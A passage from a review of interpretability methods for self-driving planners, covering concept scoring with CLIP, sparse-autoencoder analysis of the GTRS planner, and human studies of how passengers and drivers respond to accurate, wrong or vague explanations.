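CW-Net and RADP both start from a description of the scene that lists vehicles, people and lanes. An end-to-end driving model works directly from camera images, so it may have no list that an engineer could check for a stopped van or a cyclist. To get concepts from such models, researchers have tried writing a list of concepts and making the model score each image against it, or training the model without a concept list and looking for concepts in it afterwards.

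### Scoring video against written descriptions

An early example of the first approach is *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, by Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023). They asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenarios, first in general and then by topic, such as weather or lane changes. They added reworded captions from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, and removed duplicates by hand. This left 643 short descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway".

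CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, does the scoring. One network turns a video frame x into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a description s. The concept score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score(x, s) = g_image(x) · g_text(s) / (‖g_image(x)‖ ‖g_text(s)‖)

The score is highest when the lists point in the same direction. Adding a concept only requires writing a new sentence, because nobody has to label driving scenes.

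A second network then takes the 643 scores for every frame in the video and predicts the steering angle or the gap to the vehicle ahead. It also receives the car's past speed, steering angles and gaps, which don't pass through the concept layer. The model predicts what a human driver did and doesn't choose between paths.

Echterhoff and colleagues used one-minute recordings of commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly on highways, from the Comma2k19 dataset. They also used 250 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each and kept a tenth of these scenes for testing. The table shows the average error when a separate model predicted each quantity. Gaps are in metres.

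| Image information | Comma2k19, steering | Comma2k19, gap | nuScenes, steering | nuScenes, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 concepts picked at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Unnamed features from CLIP | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Unnamed features from ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| ResNet with an earlier gap predictor | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

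On the highway recordings, the same sequence model predicted the gap better with the full concept list than with unnamed features, but it predicted steering worse. This is plausible because "a car in the lane ahead" describes the gap better than it describes a bend. The earlier gap predictor, which uses no concepts, beat the full list in all four columns.

These figures are poor evidence of how much a concept layer improves or worsens predictions. A model given the past gaps could get an error much smaller than 26.5 metres by repeating the most recent gap, so the ResNet version must have trained badly. The version with 48 random concepts had an average gap error of 2 centimetres on nuScenes, but sentences about traffic can't locate a vehicle that precisely. The past gaps probably explain much of that accuracy, and chance may have contributed too, since there were only about 25 test scenes.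 Testing a version with the driving history and no images would have shown how much the concepts contributed.

To check whether the concepts were correct, Echterhoff and colleagues showed crowd workers 50 short videos from each dataset with the three concepts that came up most often. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of nuScenes videos and 90% of Comma2k19 videos. Judging by the individual answers, however, only about 58% of the displayed concepts were correct for nuScenes and 52% for Comma2k19.

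A concept may correctly describe a scene without being the reason for the prediction. When the gap was under 10 metres, the top concepts described nearby vehicles, and when it was over 50 metres, they included "a clear view" and "at night". Echterhoff and colleagues interpret these as reasons why drivers keep a shorter or longer distance. But the long gap may itself create the clear view, and gaps may be longer at night because the roads are emptier. Changing a concept's score while holding the driving history fixed would show whether the model relied on that concept, but Echterhoff and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

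Later work made it easier to get concept labels from images. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, Peng (2025) added a concept layer to an already trained driving model. Vision models located objects in each frame, and software turned the results into concept labels. Accuracy stayed similar or improved, and engineers could change the list of concepts without relabelling the recordings by hand.

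### Finding concepts in a trained planner

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) took the second approach. They studied the planners iPad and GTRS, looking at GTRS in more detail. GTRS, which won a NAVSIM competition, scores thousands of candidate trajectories using images from the front cameras (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*). It has a separate output for each sub-score, such as progress or staying in the drivable area, so researchers can trace what affects each one.

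Motzkus and Bernhard's method has five steps:

1. They record the list of numbers x that the planner computes for each candidate just before scoring it. A single number in x usually responds to several unrelated things, so naming the numbers one by one would not work.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites x as a combination of learned patterns, x ≈ Dz. Each column of D is a pattern, and each entry of z, called a unit here, measures how strongly that pattern is present. The version they chose has 256 units, of which at most 64 can be active for any one path.
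3. They look at the scenes that activate a unit most strongly and give the unit a name that fits what those scenes have in common. Heat maps, groups of similar units and tests with inputs removed provide further clues.
4. They replace a unit's value with its average and measure how much each predicted sub-score changes.
5. They set selected units to zero and check which paths the planner then chooses.

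For unit i and sub-score h, the measurement in step 4 is:

influence = average of | f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i replaced by its average) |

If replacing the unit changes a predicted sub-score from 0.98 to 0.93 in one scene, that scene contributes 0.05. A change from 0.93 to 0.98 also contributes 0.05, because the formula uses the absolute difference. A faster estimate, used to select units for this test, keeps the sign of the change.

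While researchers manipulate units, the planner has to run on the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and the reconstruction alone changes how it drives. The chosen autoencoder preserved 99.5% of the variation in x, but the extended NAVSIM score fell from 52.4 to 49.6 out of 100. A 128-unit version lowered the score to 41.8, and a 1,024-unit version raised it to 55.2, although nobody had tried to improve the driving. Small reconstruction errors can evidently change which path the planner chooses.

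### One scene in detail

In one of Motzkus and Bernhard's examples, the car is behind another vehicle at a place where it could go straight on or turn left. The planner chooses to go straight. Four units stand out:

| Unit | Name given by the researchers | Role in this scene |
|---|---|---|
| 170 and 191 | Vehicle ahead | Each highlights the same vehicle at a different moment |
| 38 | Vehicle ahead on this kind of road layout | Among the four most important units |
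| 162 | Yellow road markings at left turns | Strongly active, but lowers the score of the straight path |

Unit 162 is active because the left-turn markings are in view, but it counts against going straight. A display that listed the most active units would wrongly give "left-turn markings" as a reason for the decision to go straight. As with sub-scores, a full explanation would also need the unit's effect on the left turn, which GTRS scores too.

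The names are also less certain than they appear in the table. If 64 of 256 units are active for each path, the average unit is active for a quarter of all paths, and a handful of its strongest examples may not resemble the rest. Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that the heat maps tend to highlight the centre of the picture because of the structure of GTRS's image network, and that this could hide what a unit responds to. They say that some units may have no clear meaning.

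Traffic-light compliance is particularly hard to interpret because the planner scores the absence of a violation. A scene with no traffic light gets the highest score, so the scenes that score best may contain nothing relevant. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners score violations instead, so that a high value would correspond to something visible in the image.

### Misleading correlations

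Unit 58, which Motzkus and Bernhard associate with a vehicle close ahead, also affected the predicted traffic-light score. They attribute this to the training data, where such a vehicle often means that the car is approaching a junction or a light. The planner may therefore have learned to treat the vehicle as a sign of the light. If so, it could be less reliable at predicting a red light when the car is first in line and has no vehicle ahead.

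Alternatively, the unit may be mislabeled. It may respond to queues at junctions, including the lights, and "car ahead" may describe only the most obvious part of those scenes. Its influence on the traffic-light score would then be appropriate. To test which explanation is right, researchers could remove the light from one copy of the image and the vehicle from another, and see which change affects the unit.

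The study also found that iPad appeared not to use its rear camera. Removing that camera's image left the activity of the model's units unchanged, so a vehicle seen only by that camera could not have been a reason for the model's choices. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that other models trained on NAVSIM may not use the rear camera either. The problem is probably not universal, because *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows a planner whose scoring network attends mainly to the rear camera as the car crosses a junction. However, that is only one scene, and attention to an image doesn't prove that the image affected the choice.

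### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They selected unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several sub-scores, and units 59 and 71 because their activity was closely correlated with that of unit 177. They set all three to zero in every scene and reran the planner. The scores below are out of 100 and come from NAVSIM's rules rather than the planner's own predictions.

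| Measure | With autoencoder | Three units switched off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended score | 49.6 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Drivable area | 74.6 | 87.5 | +13.0 |
| Driving direction | 89.4 | 96.5 | +7.0 |
| Time to collision | 90.0 | 96.7 | +6.6 |
| No at-fault collision | 91.8 | 97.2 | +5.4 |
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Progress | 63.8 | 53.8 | −10.0 |

The three units affected which paths the planner chose. But some of the gain only made up for performance lost by adding the autoencoder, and the improvement over the original planner's 52.4 was 6.9 points. The planner also became more cautious, and slower paths may have avoided many violations regardless of what the three units represented. Switching off other groups of three equally influential units would show whether the gain was specific to these three.

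The weakness may also have been specific to this copy of GTRS. On NAVSIM's official second-version test, every GTRS version that Li, Yao and colleagues list had a drivable-area score of at least 88.8, higher than the manipulated planner's 87.5. The two results may not be directly comparable, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't specify which NAVSIM test set they used. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the official test, discourages reporting the extended score on other sets of scenes.

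The result has a larger gap as an explanation, because Motzkus and Bernhard never name the three units. An engineer would know that switching them off helped, but not what the planner had been getting wrong or in which situations the same change might do harm.

### What manipulation can establish

A unit can be active whenever a car brakes without contributing to the braking. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how often correlation is misleading in this way. Their planner scores 50 candidate paths using one front camera. For 270 units, they compared how each unit's activity correlated with the planner's output in ordinary scenes with how the output changed when they increased that unit. The correlation and the change were in the same direction for 57% of units when they measured braking, but for only 40% when they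 measured how sharply the path curved.

Manipulation can therefore rule out units that merely accompany a decision. It can also test the part of a unit's name that describes the car's behaviour. In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues studied a model that predicts paths from maps and object tracks. One unit was most active in scenes with left turns, and increasing its activation shifted predictions to the left in randomly chosen scenes. This is good evidence that the unit promotes left turns, but it doesn't show whether a lane marking, the route, the car's recent motion or something else in the scene normally activates it.

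Gagvani and colleagues tested whether individual units in a driving model respond to concepts such as red lights, and whether those units affect how the car drives. They used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, while keeping the car's route and recent motion the same. They recorded which units responded to each edit, then increased those units' activations one at a time. If a unit that responds to red lights helps cause the car to stop, increasing its activation should make the car brake harder.

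The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the size of a unit's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Many units that respond to a red light therefore do little to make this planner brake, or even make it brake less. The edits were also imperfect. One added a stop sign but also deleted parked cars, so a unit that changed might have been responding to the missing cars.

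Much of what the units encode comes from the car's route and recent motion rather than the image. When Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different routes and recent motions, only about a third of the variation in unit activity involved the image, alone or in combination with the other inputs. A person who names units by looking at photographs could easily label one "red light" when it responds to the car standing still.

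Manipulating a unit also gives its average effect over many scenes, whereas a passenger or investigator wants to know about one decision. To explain that decision, someone would have to change the unit in that scene and check whether the planner chooses a different path. Even then, changing one unit at a time can miss the reason, because a second unit may detect the same stopped van and keep the planner on the same path.

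### Concepts listed in advance and concepts found afterwards

A fixed list of concepts can omit information the model uses. The model by Echterhoff and colleagues had 643 descriptions, but it received its driving history separately, so none of the concepts it displayed could show how much that history mattered. A list of road scenes would also probably not have revealed that iPad did not use its rear camera, or that three unnamed units in GTRS were making its driving worse.

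Looking for concepts afterwards avoids that restriction, but people must then use their judgement to name the concepts. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues found units with no clear common property and one that seemed to fit only a single recorded scenario. Their autoencoder had 26,999 active units, too many for people to examine one by one. The 256 units in the GTRS study are easier to examine, but each may have to cover more than one idea.

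Researchers could test the names by having one person name a unit from its strongest examples and asking another, who knows only the name, to predict which new scenes will activate it. The new scenes would have to include some that activate the unit moderately. The results would give a precision and recall for each name, as the labelled recordings did for CW-Net's concepts. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after the planner is retrained, because the autoencoder learned its patterns from one version of the planner, and the name "car ahead" may no longer fit unit 58 in the next version.

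## What people ask of explanations, and what wrong explanations do

Even accurate names for a planner's concepts may leave out what people want to know. "Approaching stopped vehicle" describes a situation, but a passenger may wonder what the car is trying to do, or whether it has just made a mistake. Several experiments from 2024 and 2025 examined which explanations of a self-driving car people like, what they ask about, and how they react when the reasons given are wrong. None of them used CW-Net or another planner with concept scores, so applying their results to concept displays requires some inference.

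### Explanations by purpose

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked ordinary people to write explanations and other people to rate them. Each of the 54 writers watched short animations of seven of 14 traffic scenarios, seen from above. The researchers told them where a blue car was heading and gave them four writing tasks. In the examples below, a car turns right and stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. Average quality ratings, out of 5, are in brackets.

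| Type | Task | Well-rated example | Poorly rated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe what the car did | Not rated | Not rated |
| Purpose | Explain why it chose these actions to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Cause | Explain what influenced it | The waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn (4.78) | The crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
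| Counterfactual | Describe changes that would make it act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit them (2.13) |

For the second part, the researchers recruited 382 people and excluded 26 who failed attention checks, leaving the 356 reported in a preprint of the paper. Each rater watched one scenario and judged 13 explanations of it. The quality rating is the average of their scores for how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was. The texts and ratings are public as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

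Explanations by purpose, which psychologists call teleological, and explanations by cause both got higher quality ratings than counterfactual ones, but the estimated advantages were only 0.09 and 0.10. The examples in the table differ by more than two points within each type, so how well someone wrote an explanation evidently mattered far more than its type.

The comparison was also a little unfair to counterfactuals. The counterfactual task was to describe changes to the scene, not to give a reason, but raters judged the answers as explanations of the car's behavior. Gyevnar and colleagues note that people preferred counterfactuals in earlier experiments with simpler systems, such as one that checks whether a driver is over the alcohol limit.

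Raters also judged how much each text dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was the best predictor of quality in an analysis of all the features together. But when each feature was considered alone, mentions of the road layout or traffic laws correlated with satisfaction about as strongly (0.32) as goals did (0.31). Purpose seems to be one of several useful parts of an explanation, and 73% of the explanations combined at least two types.

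Half of the writers believed the blue car drove itself, and the other half thought it was an ordinary car. Their belief made no detectable difference to how much purpose their texts expressed or how highly raters judged them. But the rating questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the experiment can't show whether readers accept talk of purpose as readily for a machine as for a human driver.

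### Adding an aim to a concept display

A display that shows "stopped vehicle ahead" gives a cause but no purpose. The HEADD ratings suggest that the missing purpose matters little, because raters liked causes as much as purposes. The label's brevity is probably a bigger problem, since longer explanations tended to get higher ratings. "Slowing to keep a safe distance from the stopped vehicle ahead" would probably rate better because it gives the action, the cause and the purpose.

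However, saying that CW-Net was "slowing to avoid coming too close to the van" would invent an aim. Its reward layer learned to copy another planner's choices, and no part of it is known to represent a safe distance as a goal. The longer sentence would therefore be partly a rationale, while the bare label at least names a score that the planner used. The longer sentence is better justified for a planner that chooses by sub-scores. If that planner rejected a faster path because its time-to-collision estimate was worse, the sentence describes the comparison that decided the choice.

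An invented aim can also lead to wrong predictions. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that purposes are useful because they still hold when circumstances change. For example, someone who intends to drive home will find another route if the usual one is closed. So a person who believes a planner aims to protect cyclists will expect it to protect them in any manoeuvre. That expectation would have been wrong in CW-Net's cyclist tests, where the planner ignored the cyclist and a backup system stopped the car.

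Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether explaining a car's purposes helps people predict what it will do, and they list this as an open question. They also warn that a company could draw attention away from the people who designed a car by describing a crash in terms of what the car "wanted".

### The questions people ask a self-driving car

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, let people ask their own questions. In the first of two studies, 17 people each watched six half-minute videos of the view through a windscreen: two uneventful drives, two near-crashes and two crashes. They then typed questions to the car, and a hidden researcher typed the answers using experts' notes on each video. The participants asked more than 300 questions.

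| What people wanted | Share | Example | What a concept display offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know the car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "Did you see the other car try to merge?" | An answer, if the concept is on its list |
| To check a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" | Sometimes evidence for or against the guess |
| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" | Little, unless it also shows the rejected paths |
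| To regain trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" | Nothing |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" | Nothing directly |

The last column is an inference from how CW-Net works, not a finding of the study. Concept scores are mainly relevant to the first two kinds of question, which made up about a third of the total. The road-sign example is in effect a request for a recall figure, which engineers measure but a live display doesn't show.

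Two thirds of the videos showed a crash or a near-crash, so the shares don't represent an ordinary ride. People had few questions or none after the uneventful videos. This suggests that a display running all the time would, for most of the journey, explain things people had no questions about.

### How the second study measured understanding

In their second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answers improve understanding. They assigned 83 people to four groups and showed them all videos of six crashes and near-crashes. One group saw only the videos, another also read a summary of each event, a third could ask a chatbot questions, and the last had both the summaries and the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a language model several generations behind current ones.

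After each video, participants took a multiple-choice quiz about what had happened. The median score was 56.74 with only the video, 58.33 with the chatbot, and 65.07 with the summary, whether or not the chatbot was also available. The summaries made a clear difference, but the chatbot alone did not. The reported statistics imply that the analysis included 74 of the 83 participants.

The quiz has an answer key, so it is more objective than a rating, but it mostly tested knowledge of the event. The correct answers came from the same expert notes as the summaries, so people who had read a summary had already seen many of the answers. The chatbot group had to ask for them, and only 42% of its questions were about the scene in the video. The group may have scored low because people were curious about things the quiz left out, not because answering questions is useless.

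The quiz also couldn't measure understanding of a self-driving car's decisions, because the videos came from an archive of human driving. The researchers rewrote the experts' notes in the first person, as though the car were speaking. When one participant asked why the car had come so close to the vehicle in front, the chatbot answered that its attention had been on communication. It was presumably describing a human driver's distraction as if it were the car's reason. The researchers compared the chatbot's answers about the scenes with the notes and found 95% of the answers correct, but agreement with the notes doesn't show how an automated planner works.

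A separate quiz tested general knowledge of how self-driving cars work. The median score was 64 in three groups and 68 in the group with both summaries and the chatbot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot answered questions unrelated to the scene correctly only 60.6% of the time in one group and 48.2% in the other, so some participants probably learned false information.

Every participant in every group wrongly said that self-driving cars can't recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. Molaei and colleagues suggest that watching crashes had made people critical of what the cars can do. If so, participants had drawn a false conclusion about automated driving from the mistakes of human drivers. But the study didn't test their beliefs beforehand, so some may already have thought this.

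### Wrong reasons for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave people explanations that contained deliberate errors. The experiment also forms a chapter of Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). The 232 participants, who were 23.6 years old on average, watched simulated drives online. Each drive came in three versions, with explanations in speech and on the dashboard. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, they were:

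- **Accurate:** the car is braking because a pedestrian is crossing.
- **Wrong reason:** the car is braking because a cyclist is crossing.
- **Wrong action and reason:** the car is merging right because a cyclist is crossing.

Each person saw nine scenes in all three versions. Afterwards the researchers discarded three of the 27 scenes because the car drove imperfectly in them, for example by speeding. In the remaining 24, the car drove well and did exactly the same thing in every version of a scene.

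| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving therefore fell even though the driving was the same. A wrong reason alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the fall. When the explanation also misdescribed the car's action, confidence and satisfaction were each almost half a point lower if the described action would have caused a crash than if the mistake was harmless.

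The study's design probably makes these effects larger than they would be on a real journey. Participants heard three accounts of the same drive, which made the errors easy to notice, and they had nothing else to do. They said that accurate explanations mattered more than the car's driving ability when they decided whether to rely on it. But the driving was the same in every version, so it gave them no reason to change their minds about relying on the car. Their general trust in self-driving cars was about the same before and after the experiment, although afterwards they felt they understood less well why such cars make the decisions they do.

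Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, but the drop may have been reasonable. A clip of 10 to 30 seconds is little evidence of how well a car drives, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later.

Whether people should lose confidence depends on where the explanation comes from. If it faithfully reflects the planner's reasons, a false reason is evidence of a fault in the planner, and confidence should fall. If a separate program writes captions unconnected to the planner, people may learn nothing about the driving from a wrong caption. The participants couldn't tell which kind of system they were watching. It was neither, because the researchers had written the explanations.

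This also limits one remedy that Kaufman and colleagues consider, showing separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system so that passengers know the car can drive well even when its explanation is wrong. They point out that separate indicators could mislead people if the two systems are connected. The two are connected in CW-Net's main design, where the displayed scores also rank the paths.

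### When detail exposes mistakes

An explanation can avoid some errors by being vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this with 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator. Each took three rides of about four to five and a half minutes in a self-driving car that announced what it saw and why it acted.

On one ride the car used vague terms, calling every moving vehicle a "vehicle", pedestrians "road users" and traffic lights "traffic signs". On the other two it gave specific descriptions, such as that a cyclist had stopped or a light was red. One of these two rides had one error in 22 announcements, a car described as a van. The other had 12 errors in 24 announcements, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist or describing a green light as switched off. The errors never affected the driving.

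| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Times they pressed a button because they felt confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt about as safe on the ride with detailed announcements and one error as on the ride with vague announcements. When half of the announcements were wrong, they felt less safe and more anxious than on the ride with one error. Their urge to take over was stronger than on the ride with vague announcements, but not detectably stronger than on the ride with one error.

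In their written comments, 25 of the 39 passengers called the explanations on the error-filled ride implausible. Six people found the vague explanations unintelligible, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

The experiment did not include a ride without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the explanations were better than none. The three rides also followed different routes, although they had similar events. The effect of hiding errors would be clearer if passengers took the same route twice, with the same 12 perception mistakes, and heard vague explanations on one ride and specific ones on the other.

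Vague wording hid these mistakes without misstating the kind of road user, since "road user" covers both pedestrians and cyclists. It keeps passengers from worrying about mistakes that don't affect the ride, but it would equally hide a mistake that did matter. Omeiza and colleagues recognise that engineers and remote operators may need details that a passenger would rather not have.

### Why a high rating can reward the wrong explanation

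The participants in the last two experiments could catch the errors because they could see the road. They couldn't see whether a true statement about the road had anything to do with the car's decision. A rating therefore depends mostly on whether an explanation matches the scene, as these two cases show:

| Explanation | True of the road? | Faithful to the planner? | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
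| "A cyclist is ahead", when the planner has ignored the cyclist | Yes | No | High |
| "Approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road, when that score made the planner brake | No | Yes | Low |

A company that chose its explanations by passenger satisfaction would tend to favour ones that describe the road accurately, whether or not they reflect how the planner made its decisions. It could easily produce these by taking captions from the perception system, without connecting them to the planner.

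People also miss errors when nothing they can see contradicts the explanation. In the CW-Net incident that the researchers omitted from their online results, the display named the wrong cause and participants' views moved towards that cause. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants could compare "cyclist" with the pedestrian in front of them. An experiment in which every error is visible can overestimate how well people guard against wrong explanations in general.

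Low ratings can be misleading too. After watching many contradictory explanations, Kaufman and colleagues' participants said they understood the cars' decisions less well than before. That might count against an explanation system in a satisfaction survey, but the participants were probably right, and people are better off knowing that they don't understand a car than wrongly believing that they do.

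### Passengers and a display full of false alarms

Nearly all of the pedestrian alarms in the first CW-Net preprint were false, compared with half of the announcements on the error-filled ride, so a display that announced every alarm would leave passengers worse off than that ride did. Judging by the two experiments on errors, they would probably become more anxious and lose confidence in the driving. But CW-Net shows percentages on a screen instead of announcing them aloud, so passengers might stop looking at it.

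Vaguer wording would do little to help with CW-Net's false alarms. It worked in the simulator because the car had detected something real and only got its type or state wrong. CW-Net's false alarms occur where the labels record no pedestrian, and when the road is empty, "road user ahead" is no more accurate than "pedestrian ahead".

Another option is to show passengers only the concepts that the classifier detects well. The one it detected best in the preprint was "slow", which passengers can already feel. A third option is to show a concept only when the perception system confirms it. That would remove most of the visible errors but leave phantom braking unexplained. The planner would always appear to be right about the road, so passengers would trust it more than its record justified.

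A more candid display could report the disagreement: "The planner responded as if a vehicle had stopped ahead. The sensors detect none." This accurately tells the passenger why the ride was jerky, though it might well alarm them. Passengers usually can't intervene, so there is a case for not worrying them about an error that doesn't affect the driving. The case is much weaker when the error made the car brake, because passengers need to know about faults to decide whether to ride again. The company that designs the display has a financial interest in keeping them comfortable.

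An experiment could test whether telling passengers how a car's explanations are produced gives them the right amount of confidence or only lowers it. Passengers would ride in two simulated cars that make equally many wrong announcements. In one car, the announcements would come from the planner, and the errors would sometimes cause phantom braking. In the other, the announcements would come from a separate caption program, and the driving would be sound. The researchers would explain both systems to the passengers and then ask them to predict how each car will handle new scenes. Passengers who understood the explanations would expect phantom braking only from the first car, even if the second car's errors annoyed them.

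## Whether better understanding improves supervision and decisions

People in the 2026 online studies predicted a car's behaviour better when they saw CW-Net's concepts, but a safety driver also has to act on the prediction. A display can prevent a crash only if the driver looks at it, understands it, correctly predicts what the car will do, and brakes or steers in time. Each experiment below covers some of these steps, and none used a planner's concept scores.

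### Drivers who knew the limits of their cruise control

In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested whether knowledge of a system leads to better action. They studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. The drivers differed in what they knew about the system before they set off, and the car had no explanation display.

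The researchers first gave 231 people four multiple-choice questions about such systems. People with no more than one correct answer could join the "weak" group, and those with three or four could join the "strong" group. The researchers excluded the 91 people with two correct answers. Training then widened the gap, because the weak group learned only how to operate the controls, while the strong group also received diagrams and descriptions of situations the system handles badly. On a test afterwards, the strong group averaged 93% and the weak group 66%. Most of the difference came from questions about the system's limits, on which the strong group averaged 92% and the weak group 47%.

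Each group had 39 people, who drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator. In three events the cruise control failed to react to something ahead: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car that had drifted to the edge of the lane. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were really alike.

| Measure | Strong group compared with weak group | p |
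|---|---|---|
| Switching the cruise control off | More often for the motorcycle, about equally often otherwise | – |
| Time taken to switch it off | Shorter | 0.07 |
| Closest distance to the obstacle | Larger | 0.04 |
| Time to change lanes, if they left it on | Shorter | 0.11 |
| Collisions | 3, compared with 5 | – |

Gaspar and colleagues conclude that the quality of mental models "clearly impacted driving safety and performance", but their results are more modest. Only the result for closest distance is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the split of five collisions to three could easily be due to chance. Higher test scores were associated with faster switching off in all three events, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.36, so they account for about 10% to 13% of the variation in response time.

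It is also unclear how much of the difference came from understanding. In the strong group, 18 people had already driven with adaptive cruise control, compared with three in the weak group. Experienced users may be quicker with the controls, or may have seen similar failures on the road. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these earlier differences from the effect of the training. A cleaner experiment would have been to give the longer training to a random half of the 91 people they turned away.

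Drivers who understand a system better may pay more attention to the road. For example, a driver who knows that the system can miss a motorcycle has a reason to keep looking for one. *Advanced vehicle technology*, a simulator study of 78 drivers using adaptive cruise control, reports that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often during the early part of normal driving.

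### Six months with a new car

A follow-up study, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022), tracked 37 people through their first six months with a car that had adaptive cruise control. Afterwards, 27 of them drove the same simulated route as the earlier groups. Their test scores had no detectable relationship with how quickly they braked or steered in any of the three events.

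Carney and colleagues reasonably blame the small sample, since with 27 people, a correlation as strong as those in the first study would reach significance less than half the time. When they added the drivers from the first study, higher scores again went with faster responses in all three events. But this doesn't independently confirm the first study's result, because the combined data include its strong and weak groups, which differed in experience.

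The owners also learned little from six months of use. Their average score rose from 69% to 75%, which could be due to chance, while their average confidence in their answers rose from 71% to 84%. Among 12 of the 37 owners, the average score fell slightly to 67% while average confidence rose to 90%. People like this would probably benefit most from an explanation, but they may see little reason to look at one.

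### Displays for failures that give no warning

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays that drivers could use while the car was moving. The 48 participants supervised a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. Six times during the drive, the car gave no alarm and failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

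Drivers handle such silent failures badly. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a study in which 75% of participants could not keep their car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. The review adds that watching the road does not ensure a timely response.

Wang and colleagues projected information onto the driver's view of the road. One group saw perception cues, labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw intent cues, mainly a green line showing the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the green line ran through it. The driver therefore had to notice that something was missing or wrong, as with CW-Net's near-zero "close to cyclist" score beside a visible cyclist.

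Drivers took over in 186 of 218 events (85%), and the type of display did not significantly change that share. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. At night, drivers took over less often and 0.59 seconds later. When the hazard was visible from the start, they took over more often and 1.06 seconds earlier. Wang and colleagues did not test whether any display worked better at night or for hazards that were hidden at first. They had only six drivers for each combination of display and lighting, which is too few to tell.

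The displays did affect what drivers reported after each event. Perception cues raised situational awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, with ratings ranging from 2.3 to 7. Trust averaged 46 points overall, and intent cues raised it by 15.5 points, while both cues together raised it by 20.8. Showing both led to lower awareness than showing perception cues alone, perhaps because the view became too busy.

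### Awareness as the link to takeover

Wang and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate whether the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware. The analysis multiplies two estimates, the effect of a display on awareness (a) and the relationship between awareness and taking over (b). For perception cues:

indirect effect = a × b = 0.840 × 0.512 = 0.43

It also estimates a direct effect, which is any influence of the display that doesn't pass through awareness. The display's total effect is the sum of the two. The numbers below have no everyday unit, so only their signs and relative sizes are informative.

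| Display | Indirect effect, through awareness | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception cues | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Intent cues | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

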